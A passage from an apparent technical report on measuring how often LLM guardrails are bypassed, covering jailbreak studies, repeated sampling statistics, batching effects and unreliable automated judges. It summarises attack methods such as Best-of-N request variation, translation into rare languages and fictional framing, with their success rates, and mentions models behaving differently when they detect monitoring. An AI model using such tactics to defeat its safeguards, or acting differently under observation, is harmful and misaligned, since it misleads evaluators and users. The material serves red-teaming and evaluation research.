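No one could list every possible prompt. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{5{,}000{,}000}$ prompts that are exactly one million tokens long. Vassilev notes that Earth doesn't have enough resources to test every prompt that fits into a modern model. For real systems, then, the obstacle to a perfect filter is the number of prompts, since logic alone doesn't rule one out.

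### Existence is not a bypass rate

Even if every useful set of guardrails has a prompt that defeats it, bypasses could be common or rare, and easy or hard to find. An inexperienced user might find such a prompt in an afternoon, or nobody might ever type it.

Amer and colleagues show that a guard can make infinitely many mistakes with almost no effect on its average error rate. For any distribution of a model's outputs, some finite list of outputs accounts for more than 99.999% of the probability. A guard could pass the permitted outputs on that list and block everything else. It would never let a forbidden output through and would wrongly block less than 0.001% of outputs. Building this guard may be hopeless in practice, but its existence means that their theorem sets no minimum error rate.

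Both theorems conflict only with a certificate that promises no bypasses, so they are compatible with one that certifies a bypass rate below 1%. Amer and colleagues recommend that a policy defined by meaning or effect should state a tolerated error rate for a specified pattern of use and a specified adversary. A good certificate would include much the same information.

An average over ordinary use gives little protection against someone who chooses prompts in order to cause a bypass. Amer and colleagues put a lower bound on the expected loss from a single use of the system:

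$$\text{expected loss} \geq \alpha\,\sigma\,\lambda$$

Here $\alpha$ is the probability that the user is an attacker, $\sigma$ is the probability that an attacker gets a forbidden output past the guard, and $\lambda$ is the least harm such an output causes. If one use in 10,000 comes from an attacker, a fifth of attackers succeed, and each success causes at least $5 million in damage, the expected loss is at least $100 per use. This holds even if the guard makes almost no mistakes in ordinary traffic. The theorems don't provide these values, so somebody has to measure or estimate them.

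### Making attacks too expensive

The theorem still applies after each update to the guardrails, because they remain a finite set. Vassilev writes that adding axioms to Gödel's system likewise leaves you "back to where you started".

Vassilev's practical argument for continuous work is that it can raise attackers' costs. The proof does not show how to construct a jailbreak, so attackers have to search for one, and defenders can make that search harder. NIST quotes Vassilev as saying that the aim is to make it "financially prohibitive for attackers to attempt to break your AI system".

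The best argument for continuous evaluation is that it can make sustained access more expensive for attackers, and this argument works even without the theorem. Suppose that finding a new jailbreak costs an attacker $50,000. If the developer tests once a year, one jailbreak may work for the whole year. If the developer finds and closes each jailbreak within a week, an attacker who wants access all year needs 52 of them, which would cost $2.6 million, and many attackers would give up long before spending that much.

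The example assumes that the red team finds the same jailbreaks as the attackers, and that each new one costs as much to find as the last. A hurried fix might block one wording but leave a close variant that attackers could find for a few hundred dollars. Vassilev's paper says only that updating a policy with newly discovered prompts "may be effective". Testing the claim would require measuring how much effort a bypass takes before and after an update, and a bypass rate alone doesn't measure effort.

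Defenders also have to pay for the search. Vassilev concedes that it may be expensive and calls the expense "the cost of even partial security". A large company can spread it over millions of users, but a small firm that built its chatbot on another company's model may not be able to afford a permanent red team.

### What NIST found about monitoring deployed systems

Three months before the statement, NIST published a study of the practical difficulties, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026). The researchers held three online workshops in April and May 2025 to collect the views of people who monitor AI systems or study how to do it. One workshop had 33 experts from federal agencies, one had 26 outside experts and one had 157 members of a NIST consortium.

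The team also reviewed 87 papers, starting from a small set and following the references. Two reviewers sorted the workshop comments by theme, and the team sorted excerpts from the papers in the same way. The result describes what practitioners find difficult but doesn't measure how common each difficulty is. The papers all date from before July 2025.

Rao and colleagues use "monitoring" for any kind of measurement after release, including field studies and reports of incidents, so repeated bypass tests are only a small part of it. They divide the subject into six categories:

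| Category | What monitoring should establish | Some of the obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | Drift is hard to detect, and reliable labelled data are scarce |
| Operational | Whether the service stays consistent | Logs are scattered across many machines |
| Human factors | Whether the system is transparent and its output good | Little is known about who the users are and what they intend |
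| Security | Whether the system withstands attacks and misuse | Models may behave differently when they detect monitoring |
| Compliance | Whether the system follows laws and policies | The rules are complex and keep changing |
| Large-scale impacts | Whether the system promotes human flourishing | Developers can't easily follow the effects of open-weight models |

Bypass testing belongs mainly under security, but some of the obstacles listed under functionality affect it just as much. Workshop participants asked how to establish a baseline and how large a deviation from it should trigger action. Without answers to both questions, a developer can measure the bypass rate every week and still not know whether to act on the latest result.

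Other obstacles affect every category. Participants described a lack of accepted standards, and one said that "it's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how". Monitoring also costs money, needs experts who are hard to hire, and can expose users' private conversations. Companies have little incentive to report incidents, and much of the relevant information is proprietary. Unfinished standards have also delayed certification in Europe, so the lack of standards doesn't favour either side of the dispute.

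The practitioners whom Rao and colleagues consulted agreed on the need for monitoring after release, but had not settled how often to test. One asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?" Others wondered whether to test on a fixed schedule or in response to particular events. Another described third-party evaluations as "often one-off events".

### From random outputs to continuous evaluation

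Rao and colleagues begin their own case for repeated testing with randomness. Because the same input can produce different outputs, and because tests before release can't reproduce the variety of real use, they consider repeated testing after deployment necessary. Many arguments for continuous evaluation start in a similar way. In its shortest form, the reasoning is:

1. A model's outputs are random, so the same prompt can draw a refusal on one try and a bypass on the next.
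2. A single trial therefore can't establish how often the guardrails fail.
3. So developers must evaluate the guardrails continuously.

Both premises are true, but the conclusion doesn't follow from them. If one trial is too few, a tester can run more trials on the same day.

*Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) criticises safety checks that examine only one reply, generated at temperature zero. A model can pass this check and still produce harmful replies at higher temperatures. If each random reply has a 2% chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful reply in 50 is $1 - 0.98^{50}$, or about 64%. This randomness is a reason to draw more replies in a single test. A tester who draws several hundred before release will very probably find the problem without having to test again later.

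Spreading trials over time has no benefit if nothing changes between them. Suppose a tester can run 3,000 independent trials and none of them produces a bypass. If the tester runs them all on the first day, the results support the claim that the bypass rate is below 0.1%. If the tester instead runs 250 a month, the first month's results support only a bound of 1.2%, and the bound doesn't reach 0.1% until the end of the year.

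Randomness makes repeated evaluation harder to interpret. If each monthly test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, an unchanged system has about a 46% chance of causing at least one false alarm in a year.

A valid argument for continuous evaluation needs premises about change:

1. An evaluation estimates the bypass rate of one system, under the attacks that the testers used, as measured by one instrument, meaning the judge and the test prompts.
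2. After the evaluation, the system, the attackers or the instrument will change.
3. Some of these changes could make the old result misleading, and nobody can reliably predict which ones.
4. A new evaluation can reveal the problem early enough for someone to act on it.
5. So developers should repeat the evaluation for as long as people use the system.

This version of the argument does not depend on randomness. A system that always gave the same reply to the same prompt would still need a retest if its developer replaced the output filter. Randomness affects how many trials each evaluation needs, but whether another evaluation is worthwhile depends on the second, third and fourth premises.

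*Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a review of research on running machine learning systems, mentions several of these reasons together. It calls for a move beyond "deterministic PASS/FAIL testing" because outputs vary. It also notes that a provider may update the underlying model, and that a model acting as judge may reach a different verdict when someone rearranges equivalent inputs. The three problems have different remedies:

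| After the first evaluation | What the tester needs to do |
|---|---|
| Nothing changes, but replies are random | Run enough trials in the first evaluation |
| The system changes | Repeat the same tests on the changed system |
| Attackers develop new methods | Test with new attacks, even if the system is unchanged |
| The judge or the test prompts change | Check the new instrument against the old one on the same replies or the same system |

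Routine testing can most easily mislead when new attacks appear. If a developer runs the same test set every week on an unchanged system, the measured bypass rate will stay about the same even as attackers learn to defeat the guardrails, because the test set doesn't include the new attacks.

Conversely, a changed judge can make the measured bypass rate jump even though the guardrails work as before. To check for this, the tester can have the new judge score the stored replies from the earlier evaluation, which requires no new prompts to the system.

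Rao and colleagues' other reason is that laboratory tests don't resemble real use. A test that leaves out how people actually use a chatbot is wrong from the start, and repeating it repeats the omission. Repeating a test also doesn't fix the problem if a model recognises tests and behaves better during them. Observing real use would help with both problems, but that is different from rerunning the test.

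A supporter of certification could accept the argument from change and still prefer to retest only after known events. Regular testing has an advantage over this rule when the provider changes the system without telling anyone or an attacker keeps a discovery private. The old tests may be enough to reveal the provider's change, but somebody has to find the private attack independently, which is why NIST puts red teams first.

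## How random outputs affect a measured rate

A model's replies are random, so a tester who repeats a test gets a slightly different bypass rate each time. Running more trials reduces the error in the tester's estimate, but it doesn't reduce an attacker's chance of getting at least one bypass, which rises the more times the attacker repeats a request.

Suppose a harmful request has a 1% chance of causing a bypass on each try. The measured rate will typically miss the true rate $p$ by about one standard error, which for $n$ independent trials is

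$$\text{standard error} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

| Number of tries | Typical error in the tester's estimate | Attacker's chance of at least one bypass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.9 points | 1% |
| 10 | 3.1 points | 9.6% |
| 100 | 1.0 point | 63% |
| 1,000 | 0.3 points | 99.996% |

Cutting the error in a measured rate to a tenth takes 100 times as many trials. A tester can estimate the rate fairly well from 1,000 trials, but an attacker who makes 1,000 tries is almost certain to succeed. To stop that attacker, the developer has to lower the chance of success per try or limit the number of tries.

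### How often another reply changes the verdict

Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how far a single reply can mislead a tester. The study's October 2026 version covers 876 harmful prompts and four open-weight models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Larsen sent each prompt to each model under 20 sampling settings, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures between 0 and 1. (A seed is the number that starts a sequence of random draws.) A judge model sorted the 70,080 replies into refusals, partial answers and full compliance.

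Between 18% and 28% of prompts, depending on the model, received more than one label across the 20 settings. Some of these changes were only between a refusal and a partial answer. With two labels instead of three, the average share of such prompts across models fell from 24.9% to 17.8% if partial answers counted as compliance, and to 11.4% if they counted as refusals. The judge also adds randomness. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), in *The Great Pretender*, found that measured rates fell by 12 to 24 points when a jailbreak had to pass ten checks instead of one, and traced the fall to the judge.

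As expected, raising the temperature from zero to 1 increased the average share of prompts whose label changed across five replies, from 7.8% to 19.4%. The topic mattered even more. For Llama 3.1 8B, Larsen called a prompt unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 replies shared a label. Of the 112 copyright prompts, 89% were unstable, but none of the 15 self-harm prompts were. Much of the instability is therefore in an area where it is unclear what the model should refuse, so the 18–28% figure doesn't measure the share of dangerous requests that sometimes get through.

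The percentage of prompts that change label also depends on the number of replies per prompt. A prompt that draws a compliant reply 1% of the time has an 82% chance of drawing none in 20 replies, so it would usually look stable. With 200 replies per prompt, Larsen would probably have found more prompts that change label.

To work out how many replies a tester needs, Larsen treated the majority label for each prompt as correct and checked how often a smaller sample of Llama 3.1 8B's replies gave the same label. A single reply did so for 98.7% of prompts at temperature zero but only 90.3% at temperature 1. For agreement above 97%, Larsen recommends:

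- one reply per prompt at temperature zero
- three at low temperatures
- five at high temperatures
- ten when the tester pools replies from several temperatures.

The recommendation of five replies is weaker than it looks. Each prompt had only five replies at each temperature, so a sample of all five necessarily matches their majority. With 50 replies per temperature, the recommended sample might have been larger.

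These sample sizes are large enough to show how a model usually responds to a particular prompt, but too small to measure what a persistent attacker could achieve. If a prompt draws a harmful reply on 4 of 20 tries, its majority label is "refusal", and three replies will usually confirm that label. At that rate, an attacker who tries the prompt ten times has an 89% chance of getting at least one harmful reply. Similarly, Larsen reports that for the 454 combinations of prompt and model that produced full compliance at least once, the median expected number of tries before the first compliant reply was two. That median excludes prompts that succeed too rarely to show up in 20 replies.

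One reply per prompt is enough to estimate only the average one-shot rate, because errors on individual prompts partly cancel out. If the true rate is 5%, a single pass through 876 independent prompts has a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points. But the same test could mislabel nearly a tenth of the prompts.

### Why temperature zero does not guarantee identical replies

The same prompt often produces different replies even at temperature zero, where the software always picks the most likely token and the reply should therefore never change. In Larsen's experiment, all five runs at temperature zero gave identical text for 73.4% of prompts with Llama 3.1 8B, but only 17.6% with Qwen 2.5 7B.

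The differences start with rounding. Computers store most fractions with a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the sum. For example, if a calculator that keeps three significant digits adds 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 from left to right, each 0.4 is lost in rounding and the answer is 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, then 100.8, which rounds to 101.

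A model's server performs vast numbers of such additions, and their order depends on what other people are doing. *LLM-42* (2026), which proposes a way to make replies repeatable, explains how this happens:

1. The server groups requests from different users into a batch and processes them together. The size of the batch depends on the traffic at that moment.
2. The software on the chip divides up its sums differently for batches of different sizes.
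3. The sums then round differently, which slightly changes the scores that the model gives to possible next tokens.
4. If two tokens are nearly tied, the small change can put the other one first. The model then continues from a different text, and the replies drift apart.

An older explanation for inconsistent replies is that parallel processors finish in an unpredictable order. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) calls that account incomplete, because the computation can give exactly the same result every time for the same batch of requests. Users can't control which batch their request lands in. In a September 2025 post that Willison (2025) quotes, the company Thinking Machines Lab named varying server load as the main reason nearly all model services give inconsistent replies.

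Engineers can remove this source of variation with batch-invariant computation, which makes each result independent of the batch. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), Thinking Machines Lab obtained identical outputs in 1,000 runs of the model Qwen3-8B, with a slowdown of about 61.5%. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34.35% for a later version. Such a slowdown may be acceptable in a test but expensive for a service with millions of users, so the public product will often run without batch-invariant computation even if the test used it.

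### Does batching change refusals?

*A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026, ICML workshop) tested whether the batch can turn a refusal into a harmful answer. The first experiment ran each prompt under different batch conditions on three models with 1 to 3 billion parameters at temperature zero, and an automatic scorer compared the results. Safety labels, such as whether the model refused a harmful request, changed in 0.51% of cases, compared with 0.14% for capability labels, such as whether it answered a knowledge question correctly.

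These figures are weaker evidence that refusals are unusually fragile than they first appear. Of the 63 apparent changes a reviewer read, only 17 were real changes in behaviour. Many of the others were scoring errors, such as a reworded refusal counted as a change. Kadadekar's corrected rate of about 0.16% rests on one person's judgement. In a larger comparison of 15 models, safety labels changed about as often as capability labels. More of the safety changes went from compliance to refusal (159) than from refusal to compliance (81).

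The rate varied between models, from zero to 2.39%. Models whose wording changed most between batches also tended to change their refusals most, with a correlation of 0.91. A tester can therefore screen for the problem easily by checking whether the text of the replies changes, before asking a judge to assess any of them.

In the last experiment, Kadadekar reran 55 cases whose labels had apparently changed in the first experiment, both with and without batch-invariant computation. Ordinary computation produced 22 label changes, while batch-invariant computation produced none and left the text of every reply the same. This is good evidence that batching caused the changes in these small models, but it doesn't show how large the effect is in frontier models, which run across many chips.

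For most bypass tests, batching is a minor source of randomness compared with temperature. *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (ICLR 2026) found that tests with a single temperature-zero reply overestimate a model's robustness, and that drawing repeated replies raised the success rates of existing attacks by up to 37%. Fixing the random seed has a similar limitation, because it lets a tester reproduce one draw exactly but users will get other draws.

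### The best-of-k formula

If each try succeeds with probability $p$, then $k$ independent tries all fail with probability $(1-p)^k$, as in the zero-failure test. In every other case at least one try succeeds, so

$$P(\text{at least one bypass in } k \text{ tries}) = 1-(1-p)^k$$

This formula applies to a single request. A test set contains many requests with different probabilities, so the tester has to apply the formula to each request and then take the average. For $m$ requests with probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_m$, the expected best-of-k rate is

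$$\text{best-of-}k = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left[1-(1-p_i)^k\right]$$

Nguyen and colleagues point out that putting the average probability into the simple formula generally gives a different answer, and the difference can be large. For example, two systems can both have a one-shot rate of 1%. In the "even" system, every request succeeds 1% of the time. In the "split" system, 1% of requests always succeed and the rest never do.

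| Rate | Even system | Split system |
|---|---|---|
| One-shot | 1% | 1% |
| Best-of-10 | 9.6% | 1% |
| Best-of-100 | 63% | 1% |
| Best-of-1,000 | 99.996% | 1% |

These two systems are the extremes. If tries are independent, any system with a one-shot rate of 1% has a best-of-100 rate between 1% and 63%. An extra success on a request that has already succeeded adds nothing to the best-of-k rate, so the rate is lower when successes are concentrated on a few requests. The one-shot rate alone is therefore not enough to calculate the best-of-100 rate.

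A test that sends each of 1,000 requests once can't distinguish the two systems, because both would produce about ten bypasses. If the tester sends each request ten times, both systems will produce about 100 bypasses, but the even system's will be spread over about 96 requests, while the split system's will all come from the same ten. New requests tighten a bound on the one-shot rate more than repeats do, but a tester who wants to know how often repeated attempts succeed also has to send some requests more than once.

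The two systems also need different fixes. A limit of ten tries per person would cut the risk in the even system from 63% to under 10% for someone who would otherwise try 100 times. In the split system the limit would not help, because the vulnerable requests succeed the first time. The developer would have to find those requests and retrain the model or adjust a filter to block them.

### What repeated sampling has found

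Real models fall between the split system and the even system. In the temperature experiment by Chouldechova and colleagues, the one-shot rate of about 20% was compatible with any best-of-49 rate from 20% to almost 100%. The Llama 2 models they tested were closer to the split system at low temperatures and became more like the even system as the temperature rose, so the best-of-49 rate climbed.

Chouldechova and colleagues also tested whether elaborate jailbreaks achieve more than repetition. An earlier study had compared 17 jailbreak methods, allowing about 50 tries per request, with a baseline of one reply to each unaltered request. On Llama 2 7B Chat, the baseline succeeded for 31% of requests and the best jailbreak for 88%. Chouldechova and colleagues sent each of the same 160 requests 50 times, unaltered, at a temperature of 2.0. At least one reply succeeded for 83% of the requests.

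The two studies used different judges, so little can be concluded from the gap between 83% and 88%. Many of the 160 requests were fairly harmless, including one for advice on using adult dating apps, and a temperature of 2.0 is higher than most products use, so the 83% is a poor measure of how dangerous the model was. It still shows that the original comparison attributed to the jailbreaks much of the success that 50 tries could achieve without them. A fair baseline must give the unaltered requests as many tries as the attack.

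Nguyen and colleagues found a large effect at a more ordinary temperature. When they sent 50 unaltered requests to Llama 2 once each, their model judge found no successes. When they drew 100 replies to each request at a temperature of 0.8, the same judge found at least one success for half the requests, while one of the researchers, reading informally, put the figure at about 42%. The absence of successes in the single replies was not strong evidence of safety, because by the rule of three, 50 trials without a success rule out only one-shot rates above about 6%. A one-shot rate of 0.7% on every request would produce a best-of-100 rate of 50%.

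Even that 50% has a margin of error of about 14 points either way if the 50 requests are a random sample from a larger population. Drawing more replies to each request does not reduce this margin.

An attacker can vary the request instead of relying on the model's own randomness. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2025) sent many slightly altered versions of each request, so even a model that always gives the same reply to the same input could respond differently. With 10,000 tries per request, they reached success rates of 89% on GPT-4o and 78% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both models from 2024. The success rate rose with the number of tries, roughly following a power law, so it might be possible to predict.

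Some defended models stop giving way after a while. *Fail-Closed Alignment* measured the results of a similar attack over thousands of tries:

| Model | 1,200 tries | 2,400 tries | 3,600 tries | 7,200 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, no added defence | 91.4% | 96.3% | 98.0% | 98.0% |
| Llama 2 7B, defence "RT" | 40.7% | 53.3% | 56.9% | 58.0% |
| Llama 2 7B, defence "CAT" | 17.3% | 19.2% | 20.6% | 22.0% |

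The defended versions in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) behave more like the split system. Some requests succeed within the first thousand or so tries, and most of the others keep failing for thousands more. A tester who stopped at 1,200 tries would have underestimated the final rate by 17 points for RT but only about five for CAT.

*An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection* (2026) also found diminishing returns from extra replies and concluded that a moderate number is often enough to reveal most harmful behaviour that a tester could observe in practice. This advice is reasonable for common failures but could be badly wrong for a rare and very dangerous one, because a request with a 0.1% chance of bypassing the guardrail on each reply has a 98% chance of producing no bypass in 20 replies.

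### Predicting 1,000 tries from 100

Testing every request thousands of times is expensive. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, developed a method called SABER that predicts the result from a smaller test. (The first author is a different Feng from the one behind the certification test for imperfect judges.)

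If each request's probability is estimated from its successes in the small test, the best-of-k formula can give too low a prediction for requests that never succeeded. A request with no successes in 100 tries gets an estimated probability of zero, so its predicted chance of success stays at zero however many tries are made. Its true probability might be 0.3%, in which case it would succeed at least once in 1,000 tries about 95% of the time.

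SABER instead assumes that the probabilities of all the requests follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. Two numbers, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, set the shape. The density at probability $\theta$ is proportional to

$$\theta^{\alpha-1}(1-\theta)^{\beta-1}$$

For large numbers of tries, $\alpha$ matters most because it controls how many requests have probabilities close to zero. A small $\alpha$ means that many requests almost never succeed. SABER fits $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to the number of successes each request had in the small test. A request with no successes then counts as evidence of a low probability rather than a probability of zero.

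The distribution leads to a simple scaling law. After $N$ tries, most requests with a probability well above $1/N$ have succeeded at least once, and most of those well below it have not. Under a Beta distribution, the share of requests with a probability below $1/N$ is roughly proportional to $N^{-\alpha}$. The share that has never succeeded therefore shrinks at the same rate. If $B_N$ is the best-of-N rate and $C$ is a constant that depends on $\alpha$ and $\beta$, then for large $N$

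$$1-B_N \approx C\,N^{-\alpha}$$

The tester has already measured the rate at a smaller number of tries, $n$. Dividing the equation for $N$ by the equation for $n$ removes the constant, which gives what Feng, Liu and colleagues call the anchored estimator:

$$B_N \approx 1-(1-B_n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}$$

Suppose that 50% of requests succeeded at least once in 100 tries and that $\alpha$ is 0.4. Since $(100/1{,}000)^{0.4}$ is about 0.40, about 40% of the requests that failed all 100 tries should also fail all 1,000. That is 20% of all requests, so the predicted best-of-1,000 rate is 80%. The shortcut would have given about 50%. The prediction depends heavily on $\alpha$. It would be 68% if $\alpha$ were 0.2 and 92% if $\alpha$ were 0.8.

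Feng, Liu and colleagues tested the method on 159 harmful requests, using all 12 combinations of three kinds of attack, two models and two judges. They ran 10,000 tries per request in each combination to measure the actual rates, then gave SABER only 100 of those tries per request. Its predictions of the best-of-1,000 rate were off by an average of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the shortcut. When SABER was wrong, it tended to underestimate the rate.

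The method can also estimate how many tries an attacker needs to reach a given success rate. In one combination, the attack took 484 tries to succeed on 95% of the requests, and SABER predicted 466 from 200 tries. The experiments also showed that ranking attacks by one-shot rate can mislead. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one attack had a lower one-shot rate than another but a higher rate at 15 tries.

These results are good for predictions ten times beyond the data. Predictions a thousand times beyond it would depend much more on the shape of the curve near zero, where a small test provides almost no information. A standard statistical check supported the Beta distribution in nine of the 12 combinations.

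The basic model also assumes that every request will succeed eventually, which may be false for a well-defended system. For example, fitting the scaling law to the RT defence's rates at 1,200 and 2,400 tries gives an $\alpha$ of about 0.34 and predicts 68% at 7,200 tries, but the measured rate was 58%. Feng, Liu and colleagues offer an extension in which some share of requests can never succeed, so the best-of-N rate levels off below 100%. The tester still has to estimate that share, and a short test can't easily distinguish a request that never succeeds from one that succeeds once in 100,000 tries.

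### When tries are not independent

Both SABER and the best-of-k formula assume that the tries on a given request are independent and equally likely to succeed. These assumptions are roughly true when a tester draws fresh replies from a fixed model, but an attack on a real service can violate them, making the estimates too high or too low.

Providers can make later tries less likely to succeed by blocking accounts. Suppose each try has a 1% chance of success, and after each failed try there is a 5% chance that the provider detects the attack and blocks the account. Without blocking, an attacker who never gives up is certain to succeed in the end. With it, the chance of success before the account is lost is

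$$\frac{0.01}{1-0.99\times 0.95} \approx 17\%$$

The best-of-1,000 rate from a laboratory test would greatly exaggerate what this attacker can do with one account. But if the attacker can open ten accounts, the chance of at least one success rises to about 84%. The protection depends on how hard it is to open new accounts, which a test of the model doesn't measure. The protection also doesn't apply to an open-weight model that the attacker runs privately.

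Repeating a prompt is also less effective if the service stores replies and returns the same one each time, because the extra tries are not new samples. But an attacker who learns from each refusal can improve the next attempt, making the hundredth try more likely to succeed than the first. A curve fitted to blind repetition will then underestimate the risk.

The tester can partly address this by measuring attacks under the conditions an attacker would face, including account limits and blocking, instead of multiplying probabilities from single replies. If the provider blocks accounts after about 20 suspicious requests, a best-of-20 rate per account is more informative than a best-of-1,000 rate.

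### Repetition within one evaluation

If a system doesn't change, repeated tries within a single evaluation are enough to handle its randomness, but the tester has to decide how many requests to use and how many times to try each one. When Feng, Liu and colleagues divided about 800 tries in different ways, ten tries on each of 80 requests gave a smaller prediction error (2.98 points) than 20 tries on each of 40 requests (3.46) or five on each of 159 (3.42). The best division will vary with the system, but trying each request only once, or using hundreds of tries on a handful of requests, is unlikely to be a good use of a limited number of tries.

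The measured curve already includes the risk that attackers who keep trying after the evaluation ends may succeed on their five-hundredth attempt. If the best-of-500 rate was 70% on the day of the test, it will still be 70% a year later, provided that the requests, attack method, model, guardrails and settings are the same.

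## Whether judges and test prompts measure the same thing each time

Changing the judge or the test prompts can raise or lower a system's measured bypass rate even when the system and its true bypass rate stay the same. This is a bigger problem for continuous evaluation than for certification. Someone issuing a single certificate needs to know the judge's error rates only once, while someone tracking the bypass rate month by month needs to know them every month or have good reason to think they haven't changed.

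### How judge errors enter the measured rate

A judge's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real bypasses that it flags, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless replies that it flags. Suppose a tester collects $N$ replies, of which a share $\alpha$ are bypasses. The judge flags $\text{TPR}\times\alpha N$ bypasses and $\text{FPR}\times(1-\alpha)N$ harmless replies. Dividing the total by $N$ gives the observed rate:

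$$\text{observed rate} = \text{TPR}\times\alpha + \text{FPR}\times(1-\alpha)$$

Chouldechova and colleagues and Nguyen and colleagues both use this formula to explain why systems or attacks with the same true rate can get different measured rates. It works equally well for one system over time. The table applies it to a judge that catches 90% of bypasses:

| Evaluation | True rate | False positive rate | Observed rate |
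|---|---|---|---|
| Before a judge update | 2.3% | 3% | 5.0% |
| After the update, same system | 2.3% | 1% | 3.0% |
| After the update, weaker guardrails | 4.5% | 1% | 5.0% |

In the first row, real bypasses account for only 2.1 points of the 5.0%, and false alarms account for the rest. The update removes most of the false alarms, so the observed rate falls to 3.0% although the system hasn't changed. In the third row, the true rate has almost doubled, but the observed rate doesn't rise because the better judge raises fewer false alarms.

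More trials don't solve this problem. If each evaluation covered 2,000 independent replies, the fall from 5.0% to 3.0% would be about three times its standard error. The tester would have good statistical grounds for calling the fall real, even though it came from a change in the judge.

A tester who knows both error rates can rearrange the formula to recover the true rate:

$$\alpha = \frac{\text{observed rate} - \text{FPR}}{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}$$

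This correction turns the first observed rate of 5.0% back into 2.3%. But if the tester didn't know about the update and applied the old false positive rate to the new result, the corrected figure would be about 0.05%, roughly a fortieth of the true rate. When bypasses are rare, correcting with outdated error rates can be worse than not correcting at all.

False alarms also accumulate over repeated tries. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies would report at least one success in 50 tries for 39.5% of requests, even if none of the replies were harmful. If it wrongly flagged 3%, the figure would be 78%. This assumes the false alarms are independent, which they often won't be, but it shows why a judge accurate enough to measure a one-shot rate may be useless for a best-of-50 rate.

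### An audit of judges on jailbreak replies

In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) checked automated judges against human judges. They sent 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard collection, to four open-weight models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, both in plain form and with four kinds of jailbreak.

An automated judge screened all the replies, and people then labelled 6,642 of those it had flagged as harmful. They scored each reply from 1 (refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and a score of 3 or more counted as harmful. Because they assessed whether the model had complied, instructions that wouldn't work in practice could still count. Even so, they found only 1,437 (22%) of the labelled replies harmful.

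Schwinn and colleagues then tested four other judges on 2,746 of these replies, chosen so that half were harmful. The judges were right 57% of the time on average, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing. Accuracy also depended on which model wrote the replies. One judge scored 45% on Llama 3.1 8B's replies to plain requests and 58% on a larger Gemma model's replies to such requests.

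Changing the threshold at which a judge calls a reply harmful didn't help much. Across the attacks on Llama 3.1 8B, one judge scored a random harmful reply above a random harmless one between 48% and 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Schwinn and colleagues conclude that judges perform little better than chance in adversarial tests, but this is too strong as a general description. People labelled only replies that one judge had already flagged, so the set contains few of the plain refusals that almost any judge would get right. The harmless replies in the set are ones the first judge wrongly flagged, and similar judges are likely to make the same mistake. The audit also can't show how many bypasses the first judge missed.

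The judge-error formula shows how even a fairly good judge could produce the 22%. If 1% of replies are actually harmful, a judge that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 3% of harmless replies would be right about 97% of all replies, but only 23% of the replies it flagged would be harmful. Jailbreak tests can easily have a true rate this low, because some attacks make thousands of tries per request and most of them fail.

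The consequences are serious either way because bypass rates are calculated from flagged replies. Schwinn and colleagues corrected the rates for several attacks by multiplying each by the share of its flagged replies that people had found harmful. In one comparison, the Best-of-N attack had the highest reported rate but the lowest corrected rate. Attacks that generate many replies give the judge more chances to flag a harmless one, and an attack that uses a judge's scores to guide its search may learn to produce replies that the judge wrongly flags.

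Using several judges does not help when they share the same weaknesses. For some kinds of request, the judges in the audit agreed almost unanimously but were wrong. Dropping the requests that are hard to judge works better, and keeping only the 41 most reliably judged requests raised average accuracy to 70%. But this also removes harms that are hard to judge, such as subtle propaganda, and guardrails may be weakest against those harms.

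Schwinn and colleagues also recommend collecting several flagged replies per request before counting the request as a success. If each flagged reply independently had a 22% chance of being harmful, there would be a 71% chance that at least one of five was harmful.

### From refusal phrases to stricter judges

Some judges disagree because they look for different things. In the experiment described earlier, in which Nguyen and colleagues drew 100 replies to each of 50 unaltered requests, three judges assessed the results:

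- A list of refusal phrases counted any reply without one of the phrases as a success.
- A classifier trained on human preferences gave each reply a risk score.
- The language model Qwen3-30B followed written rules, which asked whether the reply refused and how specific and convincing it was.

The best-of-100 success rates under the three judges were 100%, 80% and 50%. The 100% came from a phrase list and means only that every request drew at least one reply containing none of the listed phrases. Some of those replies were incoherent. When the researchers drew one reply per request, the success rate under the same phrase list was 0%.

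The gap was even larger for an attack that translates requests into less common languages, one of eight attacks in the study's main benchmark. Nguyen and colleagues tried it on three models, with 50 requests for each model.

| Judge | Unaltered requests, best-of-100 | Translation attack |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal phrases | 100% | 96.0% |
| Trained classifier | 80% | 62.7% |
| Qwen3-30B with written rules | 50% | 2.7% |

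On one model, 31 of the 50 final replies only translated the request back into English. The phrase list counted them as successful attacks because they contained no refusal, but they gave no help with anything harmful. The translation attack ranked first of the eight attacks under the first two judges and last under the third.

A tester can't convert one judge's results into another's by assuming that one is always stricter. For an attack that hides requests in fictional scenarios, the success rate was 0% with the trained classifier as judge and 37.3% with Qwen3-30B. Nguyen and colleagues had no independent labels for the replies, so they couldn't determine which judge was right in each case. A phrase list measures whether the model refused, and the written rules measure whether it gave useful help, so their rates could differ and both be correct.

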